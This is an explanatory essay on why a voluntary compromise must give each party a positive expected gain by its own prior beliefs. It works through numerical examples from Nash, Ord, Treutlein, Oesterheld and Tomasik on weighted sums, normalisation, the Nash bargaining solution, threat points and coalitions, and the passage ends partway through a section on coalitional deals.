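# Why a compromise must offer each party an expected gain by its own prior beliefs

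## What it means for a compromise to be worth joining

In decision theory and game theory, a compromise is a joint plan in which each party works partly towards the others' goals in return for their doing the same. The parties may be traders, charities, political factions or states, and a party's goal may be its own profit or a cause it believes in. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gave an early mathematical treatment of the subject, and later writers have applied it to moral disagreements and to agents who never meet.

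A voluntary compromise has to offer every party something better than staying out. Economists call this participation condition individual rationality. Because no party can see the future, "better" has to mean better in expectation, and two parties may expect different things from the same plan. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, therefore ties the condition to players' prior beliefs about whether a trade will benefit them: "the trade has to be positive" by those beliefs, because a rational player would otherwise decline it.

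### A deal between two friends

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) illustrates this condition with an example. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants fewer animals to suffer. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, thinks that animals don't matter morally, and eats meat mostly because it is a bit more convenient. Paul could spare more animals by giving up meat, which would only slightly inconvenience him. Victoria gives only about $100 a year to poverty charities and could afford more. Each can therefore do more for the other's cause with less sacrifice than the other can. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and that Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty.

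That agreement is the compromise. The disagreement point is what each of them gets without it, when Paul still eats meat and Victoria still gives her $100.

To compute whether the deal is worth joining, we need numbers that Ord does not supply. A party's utility is a number for how good an outcome is by that party's own standards. Nash derives such numbers from a person's preferences among gambles, for instance between getting a Buick for certain and tossing a coin for a Buick or a Cadillac. If the preferences are consistent enough, utilities can be assigned so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the party's own degree of belief that it will happen.

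Victoria and Paul check on each other only once a year, so either could bear a whole year's cost for nothing. Suppose that each means to keep the bargain but is unsure of the other, and that their utilities and beliefs are these:

| | No deal | Deal, and the other keeps it | Deal, and the other lapses | Own probability that the other keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria | 20 | 28 | 16 | 75% |
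| Paul | 50 | 54 | 49 | 80% |

Victoria's expected utility is 0.75 × 28 + 0.25 × 16 = 25 with the deal and 20 without it, so she expects to gain 5. Paul's is 0.80 × 54 + 0.20 × 49 = 53 with the deal and 50 without it, so he expects to gain 3. Both should therefore join. Victoria would still expect to gain as long as she thought Paul more than one-third likely to last the year, and Paul would need a probability above one-fifth.

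Victoria's 75 percent is her prior, the probability she holds before she receives some piece of information. Suppose that after they agree to the deal, but before the year begins, she hears that Paul has tried vegetarianism before and given up within weeks. She thinks he is seven times as likely to have this history if he will lapse as if he will last. Her odds that he will last then fall from 3 to 1 in favour to 3 to 7, or 30 percent. This is her posterior, the probability she holds after taking the information into account. By her posterior, the deal is worth 0.30 × 28 + 0.70 × 16 = 19.6, slightly less than the 20 she has without it. The deal meets the participation condition by her prior but not by her posterior, even though the utilities are the same, so any statement of the condition must specify which beliefs it uses.

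### The condition as a formula

Write C for the compromise and D for the disagreement point. Let s stand for a way the world might be, such as "Paul would keep his word". Let pᵢ(s) be the probability that party i gives to s, and uᵢ(C, s) the utility that party i gets from the compromise if s is true. The participation condition is then that, for every party i,

**Σₛ pᵢ(s) · uᵢ(C, s) > Σₛ pᵢ(s) · uᵢ(D, s)**

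The left side is party i's expected utility from the compromise, and the right side is its expected utility from the disagreement point. The party's expected gain is the left side minus the right. An updateless party chooses the policy that is best by its prior and follows it whatever it later observes, so its pᵢ is always the prior.

The small i matters on both sides. Paul may be certain that he will keep his word, and he may be right, but Victoria's gain depends on her 75 percent estimate until something changes her mind. She also can't compare a hopeful forecast of the deal with a gloomy forecast of life without it, because both forecasts must come from the same set of beliefs.

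A party may face a gamble if it refuses a compromise, just as it may if it joins one. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a winner-takes-all struggle between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who would remove much of the wilderness to end the suffering in it. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50 from fighting on. If the welfarists instead spare the animals the ecologists care about most, each side might get an outcome worth 60 for certain, an expected gain of 10.

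The formula needs care when a party's own choice is evidence about what the others will do. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* studies agents in distant parts of the universe who cannot communicate, but who reason so similarly that if one cooperates, the others probably do too. It defines the gain as expected utility given the compromise minus expected utility given no compromise. The two terms may use different probabilities, because the party conditions on joining in the first and on staying out in the second, though both sets of probabilities come from the same beliefs. Oesterheld doubts that "no compromise at all" is always the right disagreement point to subtract, and this choice is open to dispute in ordinary bargaining too.

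### Why the gain must be more than zero

Some statements of the condition are weaker. Tomasik requires only that a compromise offer each faction at least what it would expect from fighting on. Treutlein's axioms for bargaining solutions also include a weak version ("greater than or equal to"), though he mentions a strong version ("greater than") too.

The two versions differ only where a party's expected gain is exactly zero. If Victoria thought Paul had exactly a one-third chance of lasting the year, she would expect 20 with or without the deal and so would be indifferent. She could join without making a mistake, but Paul could not count on her joining. Any drawback that the figures leave out, such as an awkward evening of negotiation, would make the deal worse for her than no deal.

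Tomasik describes a contest between one agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples, where the first has twice the power of the second. If each agent values resources in proportion to their amount, the paperclip maker is indifferent between a two-thirds chance of getting everything and a guaranteed two-thirds share. The staple maker is likewise indifferent between a one-third chance of getting everything and a guaranteed third. Dividing the resources therefore makes neither of them better off, unless fighting would use some of the resources up.

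The strict condition also rules out less than it seems to. Suppose one plan helps Victoria without affecting Paul, and another helps Paul without affecting Victoria. A coin toss between the two gives both of them a positive expected gain. Treutlein makes the general point that if each member of a group could gain without pushing the others below the disagreement point, some mixture of plans benefits them all. The strict condition therefore excludes only parties whom no plan can benefit except at someone else's expense, and they have no reason to take part anyway.

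### Rescaling, and comparing one person's gain with another's

We cannot infer from the 20 and the 50 in the table that Paul is better off than Victoria. Each person's utilities describe only that person's preferences among gambles, and many sets of numbers describe the same preferences equally well. Nash notes that if u is a suitable utility function, so is au + b for any positive a and any b. Oesterheld makes the same point with u, 100u and 0.01u, none of which is the natural choice.

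This makes no difference to the participation condition. If a party's expected utilities are E(C) and E(D), then after rescaling its gain is

(a · E(C) + b) − (a · E(D) + b) = a · (E(C) − E(D))

The b cancels out of the gain, and the a, being positive, rescales the gain without changing its sign. If all of Victoria's utilities are multiplied by 100, her gain of 5 becomes 500, and she still joins. Each party can therefore check the condition alone, using any scale for its own utilities, and nobody has to compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

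Whether a compromise divides the gains equally depends on the scale chosen for each party's utilities, which their preferences don't determine. In an example of Nash's, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. On Nash's figures, Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him for goods worth 20, a gain of 12, while Jack gives up goods worth 4 to him for goods worth 9, a gain of 5. But Nash says the utility functions are arbitrary, and multiplying Jack's numbers by 2.4 makes both gains 12 without changing the barter or either man's preferences.

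If both parties value money in direct proportion to the amount, Nash's solution gives them the same money profit. Treutlein holds that splitting gains equally makes sense only where such a common currency exists. Oesterheld nonetheless proposes that a compromise should give every party the same expected gain, and he accepts that this involves comparing utilities between persons. He argues that a mistake in the comparison does limited harm, because the wrong scale gives some parties more of the gains and others less, but everyone still gains something.

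### Good outcomes, fairness and total utility

A deal can be worth joining and still turn out badly. Ord describes two people who by default will each spend Sunday afternoon on a project of their own. Together they would achieve much more, but each thinks that joining the other's project would be slightly worse than working alone. So they toss a coin and both work on the winner's project. Suppose working alone is worth 10 to each, having help with one's own project 16, and helping with the other's 9. Before the toss, each expects 12.5, a gain of 2.5. After it, the loser gets 9 and would have done better working alone. Nash also allows for this, remarking that a fair bargain may consist of a lottery over who gains. Conversely, if Victoria had thought Paul only 25 percent likely to last, she would have expected 19 from the deal and should have refused it, even if Paul then went the whole year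 without eating meat.

A compromise can also meet the condition and still seem unfair. Suppose that the deep ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning their struggle with the animal welfarists, so that the two sides expect 80 and 20 from fighting on. Using an assumed curve of possible deals, Tomasik finds that the bargain that maximises the product of the two sides' gains gives about 88 to the ecologists and 34 to the welfarists. Both sides have reason to sign, since they gain about 8 and 14, but anyone who thinks that they deserve an equal say will find the deal unjust. Tomasik grants that it conflicts with common intuitions about fairness and sees no way around this, because compromises reflect the parties' relative power. A compromise that treats the parties equally can also fail the condition. In an example of Oesterheld's, a beggar and a millionaire adopt a compromise that gives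 equal weight to the preferences of each. The millionaire then devotes half of her resources to the beggar's wishes, gets little in return, and would be better off without the compromise.

The plan with the highest total utility may leave someone worse off. Treutlein constructs a game in which player 1 can give up 1 unit of utility to bring player 2 a benefit of 3. Player 2 has nothing to offer in exchange, because its only alternative to its default action would lower player 1's utility by 3 and its own by 1. With the disagreement point at zero for both, the total is highest when player 1 makes the sacrifice. That leaves player 1 at −1 and player 2 at +3, so player 1 has no reason to agree. The same plan still has the highest total after Treutlein puts the two utility functions on a common scale by adjusting for how widely each varies across the four possible outcomes, so the result isn't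 due to an unlucky choice of scale.

That plan is also Pareto-optimal, meaning no change to it could make one party better off without making another worse off, each judging by its own beliefs. Pareto-optimality doesn't depend on the disagreement point, so it cannot guarantee that anyone gains by joining. Ord illustrates this with a diagram of possible deals. Four of them are Pareto-optimal, but two of those four leave one party below its default, so a party trading freely would refuse them.

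In Bill and Jack's barter, by contrast, both have reason to accept the deal although it does not maximise their total gain. On Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a total of 17. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack, Bill would gain 14 and Jack 4, for a total of 18. Both bargains satisfy the participation condition, but Jack prefers the first because he gains more from it.

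## Why a rational party refuses a compromise with no expected gain

The case for the participation condition rests on four premises:

1. A party ranks its options by expected utility, using its own utility function.
2. Joining the compromise is voluntary, so refusing is one of the options.
3. A party that refuses gets its disagreement point.
4. The only probabilities a party can act on are its own.

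A party therefore refuses a compromise from which it expects to lose, and has no reason to join one from which it expects to gain nothing. An expected gain is necessary for agreement but not sufficient, since a party may turn down a deal that offers it a gain in the hope of negotiating a better one.

### Objections to the premises

People who altruistically give up more than they get back can still be ranking options by their own expected utility, because a utility function includes whatever a person cares about. Victoria's, for example, includes the suffering of animals she will never meet. In Treutlein's game, player 1 can give up 1 unit of utility so that player 2 gains 3. If player 1 also cares about player 2's gains, half as much as about its own, the sacrifice is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 to player 1, so player 1 should make it.

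This reply would explain nothing if we could adjust the utilities after seeing what someone accepts, since every choice would then count as a gain. We have to infer the utilities from other evidence, such as the person's choices among other gambles. Someone who shows no concern for player 2 in any other choice, and who expects nothing back, makes a mistake by accepting the −1.

Coercion raises doubt about whether joining is always voluntary, but it isn't a counterexample to the argument. If a gang will burn down a shop unless the shopkeeper pays protection money, he still compares two options by his own expected utility, and paying is better than refusing. If the gang simply takes the money, he makes no choice and the argument doesn't apply to him. A deal can therefore meet the condition and still leave a party worse off than if the other side had never appeared. Nash avoids this problem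 by considering only cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Treutlein thinks coercion should not matter among agents who have no contact, because they make no explicit threats, though he does not rule out that threats play some part.

One objection is that fairness may bind a party even when it expects to lose. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a blog post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of two brothers who share a pizza when one of them is much hungrier. Before knowing who would be hungrier, both would have wanted the hungrier brother to get more than half. The less hungry brother now knows that this rule gives him less than half. According to the objection, he wrongs his brother if he insists on half, even though half is the default.

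If he minds wronging his brother, refusing is worth less to him, perhaps by enough to make the unequal split his better option. If he doesn't mind, other people can still blame him or make him share, but they can't show that he has miscalculated. If he is updateless, however, he still judges the rule by the beliefs he held before he knew who was hungrier, and by those beliefs he expected to gain. CLR doubts that parties to a large compromise can find such a neutral starting point, because most of them have a rough idea from the outset whether it will favour them.

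Other people's knowledge can affect a party's choice only by changing what the party believes. This answers the remaining objection, that a party should sometimes defer to people who know more. Suppose Victoria gives Paul only a 25 percent chance of lasting the year without meat, which is too low for her to join, while a friend who has known him since childhood gives him 60 percent. At 60 percent, the deal is worth 0.60 × 28 + 0.40 × 16 = 23.2 to her, more than the 20 she has without it. If Victoria trusts the friend completely, she will adopt his estimate as her own and join. If she trusts him somewhat and moves to 40 percent, she expects 20.8 and still joins. If she suspects that he is covering for Paul, she stays at 25 percent and declines. Treutlein applies the same reasoning to players who know very little about a trade, since they still have some beliefs by which to judge it.

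### Harsanyi's weighted sum

We could instead design a compromise from the point of view of the group, by looking for one compromise utility function that all the parties will maximise. The economist John Harsanyi worked out what such a function must look like in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that the preferences of each person and of the group all obey the rules of expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every person in it is. As Mongin (1994) states the result, the group's utility must then have the form

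**u\* = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b**

If the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility can depend only on the list of the members' utilities. If a fair coin decides between plans P and Q, each member's expected utility is the average of that member's utilities for the two plans, and the group's expected utility is the average of its own. Averaging the members' lists therefore always averages the group's utility, and only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property.

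Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) recounts, but later writers supplied correct proofs. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a group departs only slightly from its members' unanimous preferences, its utility is still close to a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem requires everyone to use the same probabilities, so it fails when the parties' priors differ.

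Parties who act separately also need to maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose Ann can turn 1 unit of her utility into 1 unit for Ben, while Ben can turn 1 unit of his into 2 units for Ann. If Ann gives up 1.5 units for Ben and Ben gives up 1 unit for Ann, each ends up with 0.5 more than before. Treutlein proves that parties who maximise differently weighted sums can leave such gains unused, assuming that the parties' contributions simply add up and that the boundary of what each can contribute is smooth.

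But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Oesterheld points out that it even allows one party to have all the weight. Harsanyi favoured equal weights, but that doesn't fix the parties' relative influence until we choose a scale for each utility function, since multiplying a party's utilities by 100 has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 100. Harsanyi's assumptions also leave out the disagreement point, since they concern only how the group ranks plans. If we fix the weights without considering the disagreement point, some party may refuse the plan with the highest weighted sum.

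### Scaling every utility from 0 to 1

One common way to fix the weights is to set the utility of each party's worst possible outcome at 0 and of its best at 1, then add up the utilities. Karni and Weymark, who build on Harsanyi's theorem to characterise this method, call it relative utilitarianism. The method looks neutral because every party's utilities cover the same range.

Oesterheld objects that some parties would have no reason to accept a compromise that maximizes the sum of everyone's utilities, each scaled from 0 to 1. His millionaire and beggar are the simplest case. To put numbers on it, suppose the millionaire has 100 units of resources and the beggar has 1, but the beggar's unit does three times as much for the millionaire's projects as one of her own. Each person's utility rises with the square root of the resources serving their goals. If the beggar gives up his unit and gets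 2 in return, the millionaire has the equivalent of 101 and the beggar has 2, so both gain. But the sum of the scaled utilities is highest when she has about 51 and he has about 52. She refuses that compromise because she would lose nearly half of what she has.

The method can also fail when the parties are equally powerful. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares mostly about one aim, which is very rarely attainable. A second agent divides all outcomes into good and bad, and most decisions affect her chance of a good one. Suppose each agent will make one decision, which can normally add either 0.001 to the first agent's utility or 0.1 to the second's. With probability 1 in 10,000, the first agent's main aim is within reach, and each agent can then add 0.5 to his utility.

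If both agents maximise the sum, he will almost certainly spend his decision on her goals and lose about 0.001 of his own utility. In return, she will help him if his great aim becomes achievable, which is worth 0.5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00005 in expectation. His expected loss is about twenty times his expected benefit, so he should refuse the compromise. Oesterheld concludes that scaling from 0 to 1 may be less neutral than it seems, because a party that knows it will benefit from the scaling is biased towards accepting it.

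*Rational Bargaining* (2026) derives a similar method from a set of axioms. Its rule divides each party's utility by its maximum and then maximises the sum. Utilities there are never negative, so if zero is each party's disagreement point, nobody can lose, but a party can still gain nothing. For example, suppose one plan gives two parties their best outcomes and leaves a third at its disagreement point, and another plan does the reverse. The sum is 2 under the first plan, 1 under the second, and somewhere in between for a lottery over the two. The rule therefore chooses the first plan and leaves the third party with no gain, although a lottery would have given all three an expected gain.

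### Scaling by variance

Oesterheld is more hopeful about variance normalisation, which rescales the utility functions to have equal variance across the possible outcomes. Its supporters have shown that, under strong assumptions about what is unknown, it makes every party equally likely to change which option the group ranks highest. That is a good property for a vote, where the losers must accept the result, but a party to a voluntary compromise can leave.

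Treutlein objects to this method with the game in which player 1 can sacrifice 1 unit for player 2. The four outcomes are worth 0, −3, −1 and −4 to player 1, and 0, −1, 3 and 2 to player 2. Player 1's average is −2 and player 2's is 1. Each player's utilities lie 1 away from the average in two outcomes and 2 away in the other two, so they vary equally widely and get equal weight. The method therefore selects the outcome worth −1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, which player 1 will refuse.

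The problem remains even when a compromise could benefit both players. No outcome of the original game gives player 1 more than 0, which arguably makes it a poor test, so suppose we add a third action for player 2 that lowers its own utility by 2 and raises player 1's by 1.5. If player 1 makes its sacrifice and player 2 takes the new action, they get 0.5 and 1, and both gain. But rescaling by variance across the six possible outcomes gives a unit of player 1's utility slightly less weight than a unit of player 2's. Player 1's gain of 1.5 therefore doesn't outweigh player 2's loss of 2, and the method still selects the outcome where player 1 gets −1 and player 2 gets 3.

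### Dividing six cakes

So far the weights have failed because somebody fixed them without regard to the disagreement point. In an example of Oesterheld's, adjusting the weights doesn't help much either. Three players own strawberry and vanilla cakes and can send one another any amount. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and player 3 likes both equally. If a player eats s strawberry cakes and v vanilla cakes, the utilities are

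**u₁ = s + 2v, u₂ = 4s + v, u₃ = s + v**

Player 1 starts with one cake of each flavour, player 2 with three vanilla cakes and player 3 with one strawberry cake. Their utilities are therefore 3, 3 and 1. Oesterheld proposes to give player 1 one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 one strawberry cake, and player 3 two vanilla cakes. That raises the utilities to 5, 4 and 2, so all three have reason to agree.

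Suppose the players maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. Each flavour goes entirely to the player for whom a cake of that flavour adds the most weighted utility. There are only two flavours, so at most two players get any cake unless there is a tie. With equal weights, player 1 gets all four vanilla cakes and player 2 gets both strawberry cakes, which gives players 1, 2 and 3 utilities of 8, 8 and 0. Total utility rises from 7 to 16, but player 3 would lose its only cake, so it refuses the compromise.

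A plan that maximises the weighted sum of utilities can give all three players cake only if the weights make some flavour equally valuable to two of them. With weights of 2, 1 and 4, a strawberry cake adds 4 to the sum whether player 2 or player 3 eats it, and a vanilla cake adds 4 whether player 1 or player 3 eats it. One plan that maximises the sum improves slightly on Oesterheld's by having player 1 swap its strawberry cake for one of player 3's vanilla cakes. This raises player 1's utility to 6 and leaves player 3's at 2, so the sum is 2 × 6 + 1 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 24. But the sum is also 24 if player 3 eats all six cakes.

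We also can't break the tie by adjusting the weights slightly, because player 3 gets everything if its weight rises to 4.01 and nothing if it falls to 3.99. We need another rule for choosing among the tied plans. Oesterheld suspects that weights giving everyone an equal gain will exist if each party's expected utility changes continuously with the weights, but here the expected utilities jump.

### Equal expected gains

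Oesterheld's own rule, that every party should have the same expected gain, requires more than the participation condition. The gains must also be positive, because they are equal even when there is no deal or when everyone loses the same amount.

In the cake example, the best plan with equal gains raises each player's utility by about 1.57. Player 1 gets about 2.29 vanilla cakes, player 2 gets about 1.14 strawberry cakes, and player 3 gets the rest. But this plan depends on the scales of the utility functions. If we write player 2's utility as s + v/4, which describes the same preferences, then player 2 gets 1.85 strawberry cakes under equal gains, and players 1 and 3 each gain only 1.1. All three players gain on either scale, but Rachmilevitch notes this dependence on scale as a defect of the rule, which economists call the egalitarian solution.

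Oesterheld also suggests making the gains to each set of values proportional to the resources its holders contribute. Otherwise, an agent who knows that someone with the same values has already joined might gain nothing by joining.

CLR likewise proposes to set the weights so that everyone has the same expected gain, perhaps adjusted for power, but warns that this works only if the parties actually maximise the weighted sum. If they instead settle for any action that the compromise utility function rates as positive, they may pick popular projects that help many parties, and a party whose goals are unusual or hard to serve can expect to lose. Before joining, such a party has to consider what the others are likely to do, which may fall well short of what they agreed to.

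### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash offers a rule that doesn't depend on the choice of scale. The parties consider only plans under which nobody loses, and choose the one that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. Without that restriction, two losses of 5 would have the same product as two gains of 5. Multiplying one party's utilities by 100 multiplies every plan's product by 100, so the same plan still has the highest product. If any plan gives everyone a gain, the highest product is greater than zero, so the chosen plan also gives everyone a gain and meets the participation condition.

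For the cakes, the Nash solution gives gains of about 1.83, 3.67 and 0.92. The utilities under the various plans are as follows:

| Plan | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Does everyone gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 3 | 3 | 1 | |
| Oesterheld's redistribution | 5 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Highest sum, equal weights | 8 | 8 | 0 | No |
| Equal gains, utilities as first written | 4.57 | 4.57 | 2.57 | Yes |
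| Nash solution | 4.83 | 6.67 | 1.92 | Yes |

The Nash plan is one of the plans that tie for the highest weighted sum of utilities under the weights 2, 1 and 4. Each player's weighted gain is about 3.67, so the plan also divides the gains equally in those units. Treutlein notes that every Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum, and he recommends choosing the plan first and deriving the weights from it. The parties can then check that everyone gains before they adopt any weights, although when plans tie, as they do here, the parties must agree on the plan as well as the weights.

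Nash derived the product rule for two people from simpler assumptions. He assumed that they never choose a plan if another would be better for both, and that if they would choose a plan from a large set, they would also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. He also assumed that two people in symmetrical positions gain equally, and that changing the scale of a utility function doesn't change which plan they choose.

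We can scale each person's gains so that the plan with the highest product of gains gives each person a gain of 1. No available plan can then have a total gain above 2. If one did, the two people could mix a small chance of it with a large chance of the first plan, and the product would exceed 1. We can now add plans to make the set symmetrical while keeping every total at 2 or below. The two must choose gains of 1 and 1 from this larger set, because it is symmetrical and they reject any plan that another beats for both. That plan was also in the original set, so they must choose it there too.

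Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that the participation condition can replace the assumption that the parties never choose a plan when another would be better for both. Suppose a rule gives every party a positive gain but is wasteful, choosing gains of 2 and 3 when 4 and 3 are available. Now halve the scale on which the first party's gains are measured, so that the plan worth 4 and 3 is written as 2 and 3. If parties can always give up some of their gains, the new set of options lies inside the old one. Since the rule chose 2 and 3 from the larger set, it must also choose 2 and 3 from the smaller one. But a change of scale makes no difference to the decision, so the rule must also choose the plan formerly written as 2 and 3, which is now 1 and 3. It can't choose both, so a rule that gives every party a positive gain can't be wasteful.

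This proof needs strictly positive gains. Half of zero is zero, so a rule that never agrees to anything would avoid the contradiction. Roth adds that the weaker requirement that nobody loses is enough if we exclude that rule, and that the result holds for any number of players.

Nakayama (1988), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected-Utility Maximization*, derived the same solution from individual choice. Each of two players has beliefs about what the other will do and makes the decision with the highest expected utility by those beliefs. Given three axioms about how the players form their beliefs, their decisions lead to the Nash solution.

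Diskin and Felsenthal (2007), in *Individual rationality and bargaining*, argue that a rational player should demand more than a gain over Nash's disagreement point. If every Pareto-optimal agreement is worth at least 4 to a player, he should not settle for 3, even if he would get 0 without an agreement. He should also refuse anything less than he could get by acting alone. They therefore propose a new reference point for measuring gains, which requires changing two of Nash's axioms and leads to a different solution.

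## What each party compares the compromise with

A party can't tell whether a compromise offers it a gain until it knows what would happen if it refused. The deal might collapse, the others might carry on without it, or some of them might make a smaller deal among themselves. The same compromise can be better for the party than one of these outcomes and worse than another.

Oesterheld adapts a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people get the same letter and must answer C or D without talking to one another. Each C gives every other participant $2, while each D gives its sender $5. The participants care only about their own money. If they compromise and all answer C, each gets 19 × $2 = $38.

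Suppose Dana, one of the twenty, compares the compromise with a world in which nobody compromises. Everyone then answers D and she gets $5, so she gains $33 from the compromise. But if she compares it with staying out alone, the other nineteen still answer C. She gets $38 from their answers plus $5 from her own, so joining costs her $5.

She could also use her decision theory to work out what to expect if she refuses. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of her choice. Her letter can't influence the other letters, so D always pays her $5 more than C. Evidential decision theory judges each option by what is probably true if she chooses it. If the participants think alike, her answer is evidence about theirs. Suppose she expects each of the others to answer C with probability 80 percent if she answers C, and 20 percent if she answers D. She then expects 0.80 × $38 = $30.40 from C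 and 0.20 × $38 + $5 = $12.60 from D.

| What Dana expects if she refuses | Joining | Refusing | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody compromises | $38 | $5 | $33 |
| The other nineteen carry on | $38 | $43 | −$5 |
| Her answer is evidence about theirs | $30.40 | $12.60 | $17.80 |

On the evidential view, her gain is $38 times the difference between the two probabilities, minus $5. It is positive if her answering C makes each of the others at least 14 percentage points more likely to answer C.

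Oesterheld's formula subtracts the outcome with no compromise. He offers the other two comparisons as alternatives, and warns that the one based on decision theory is hard to calculate. But to decide whether to accept, Dana has to compare the compromise with what she expects to get by refusing. The outcome with no compromise is the right comparison only if she thinks her refusal would end the deal or indicate that the others are refusing too. The $33 is still useful if the twenty want to judge the arrangement as a whole.

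### A party whose values others already serve

Oesterheld suggests measuring a party's gain from taking part by comparing the full compromise with the same compromise without that party. In the second case, the remaining members also drop the party's utility function from the weighted sum they maximise. He likens this to voting power, which depends on how often one voter's ballot changes the result.

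By this measure, a party may gain very little if someone in the compromise already shares its values. Suppose Victoria and Paul have made their deal, and their friend Vera cares about animals exactly as Victoria does. Paul's year without meat raises Vera's utility from 20 to 28, whether or not she contributes. If she joins on Victoria's terms and gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty, Paul does no more than before and her utility is 26. That is 6 more than with no deal, but 2 less than if she leaves the contribution to Victoria. Victoria could reason the same way about Vera, and if each waits for the other to contribute, Paul will keep eating meat.

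Oesterheld's proposal to tie gains to the resources contributed would help here. If Vera's money also persuades Paul to give up eggs, and this is worth 4 to her, she gets 30 by joining and 28 by staying out. Even without that concession, she might join if she and Victoria think so much alike that her own refusal would be a sign that Victoria would refuse too.

### The Nash equilibrium and the threat point

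If a deal fails, one natural forecast is that the parties will play a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party could gain by changing only its own. Treutlein pays special attention to additively separable utilities, where each party's utility is a sum of separate contributions, one from each party's action. With such utilities, each party in equilibrium does what is best by its own values.

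In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended his theory of bargaining to situations in which the players can make threats. Each player chooses what he will do if they fail to agree. The two then apply the Nash bargaining solution, measuring their gains from the outcome those choices would produce. Each player therefore chooses his threat for its effect on the bargain. At the threat point, neither player could get a better bargain by changing his threat.

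In an example of Treutlein's, the two disagreement points lead to very different bargains. Call his players Ruth and Carl, and let the first number in each cell be Ruth's payoff:

| | Carl helps Ruth | Carl serves himself | Carl harms Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth helps Carl** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **Ruth serves herself** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

In the Nash equilibrium, Ruth and Carl both serve themselves and each gets 3. With that as the baseline, the Nash bargaining solution is for both to help each other, which gives each of them 4. At the threat point, Carl harms Ruth while she serves herself, so she gets −3 and he gets 2. With the threat point as the baseline, the solution is for Ruth always to help Carl, and for Carl to help her with probability one-quarter and otherwise serve himself. Ruth then gets 2.5 and Carl gets 4.75. Ruth gains 5.5 over the threat point, but she gets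 less than the 3 she would have had if both had served themselves.

The threat works because carrying it out would leave Carl only 1 below his equilibrium payoff but Ruth 6 below hers. If she thinks he will carry it out with probability q and otherwise act in his own interest, she expects 3 − 6q from refusing. That is less than 2.5 when q exceeds one-twelfth, so even a threat she mostly disbelieves can make the bad bargain her better option.

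But Carl would have no reason to carry out the threat after she refused, since serving himself would then give him 3 instead of 2. He needs a way to bind himself in advance. Nash derives the threat point partly from the assumption that a player never benefits from having fewer strategies. This is doubtful for people who can't bind themselves. When two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, a driver with a jammed steering wheel has an advantage. If the drivers could commit themselves at will, the jam would give no advantage, because either driver could commit to not swerving.

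Treutlein therefore doubts that the threat point suits bargaining between humans, who often can't make such commitments credible. He also thinks rational agents can reasonably refuse to give in to coercion, and so refuse to measure their gains from a threatened outcome. A reputation for refusing would protect Ruth, since Carl would lose by harming her and get nothing in return. Merely calling the equilibrium her disagreement point would not protect her. If Carl has already bound himself, she will lose 5.5 by refusing.

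Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply Nash's approach to two-person repeated games with contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in his original one-off setting. Treutlein also shows that evidential reasoning doesn't rule out a bargain struck under threat. If Ruth believes that Carl will harm her unless she accepts, accepting has the higher expected utility for her, and her belief can be consistent with what they both do.

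Threats can matter even more if utility is transferable, meaning that the parties can pass it to one another, as they could with money that each values in proportion to the amount. Ruth and Carl could then both help, for a total of 8, and split the surplus of 9 over the threat point equally, leaving her with 1.5 and him with 6.5. Kalai and Kalai, in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, find that for two people with transferable utility, all the major solutions with variable threats coincide, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten. All of these solutions assume that threats count, so their agreement settles how much Carl's threat is worth under that assumption, but not whether Ruth should let it count.

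### Smaller deals among some of the parties

With three or more parties, one party's refusal need not end all cooperation. Treutlein distinguishes a bargaining game, in which one refusal sends everyone back to the disagreement point, from a coalitional game, in which any group can make its own agreement. In superrational cooperation, agents cooperate without contact because their choices are evidence about one another's. He thinks this is really a coalitional game.

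Suppose A, B and C are charities with transferable utility. If all three work alone, each gets 4. If A and B join forces, they get 6 each, but C gets only 2 because they drop some work that happened to help C's cause. If all three cooperate, they have 15 to divide. C can't achieve anything extra by pairing with just A or just B.

The three might compare their compromise with working alone and divide the surplus of 3 equally, so that each gets 5, a gain of 1. A and B would then have 10 between them, but they could have 12 without C. They need at least 12 to stay in the compromise, which leaves C with at most 3. C would gain from this if its alternative is 2, but lose if its alternative is 4.

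| If a party refuses | Disagreement point for A, B, C | Shares after an equal split of the surplus | Total for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three work alone | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5 | 10 |
| The other two do the best they can | 4, 4, 2 | 5.67, 5.67, 3.67 | 11.33 |
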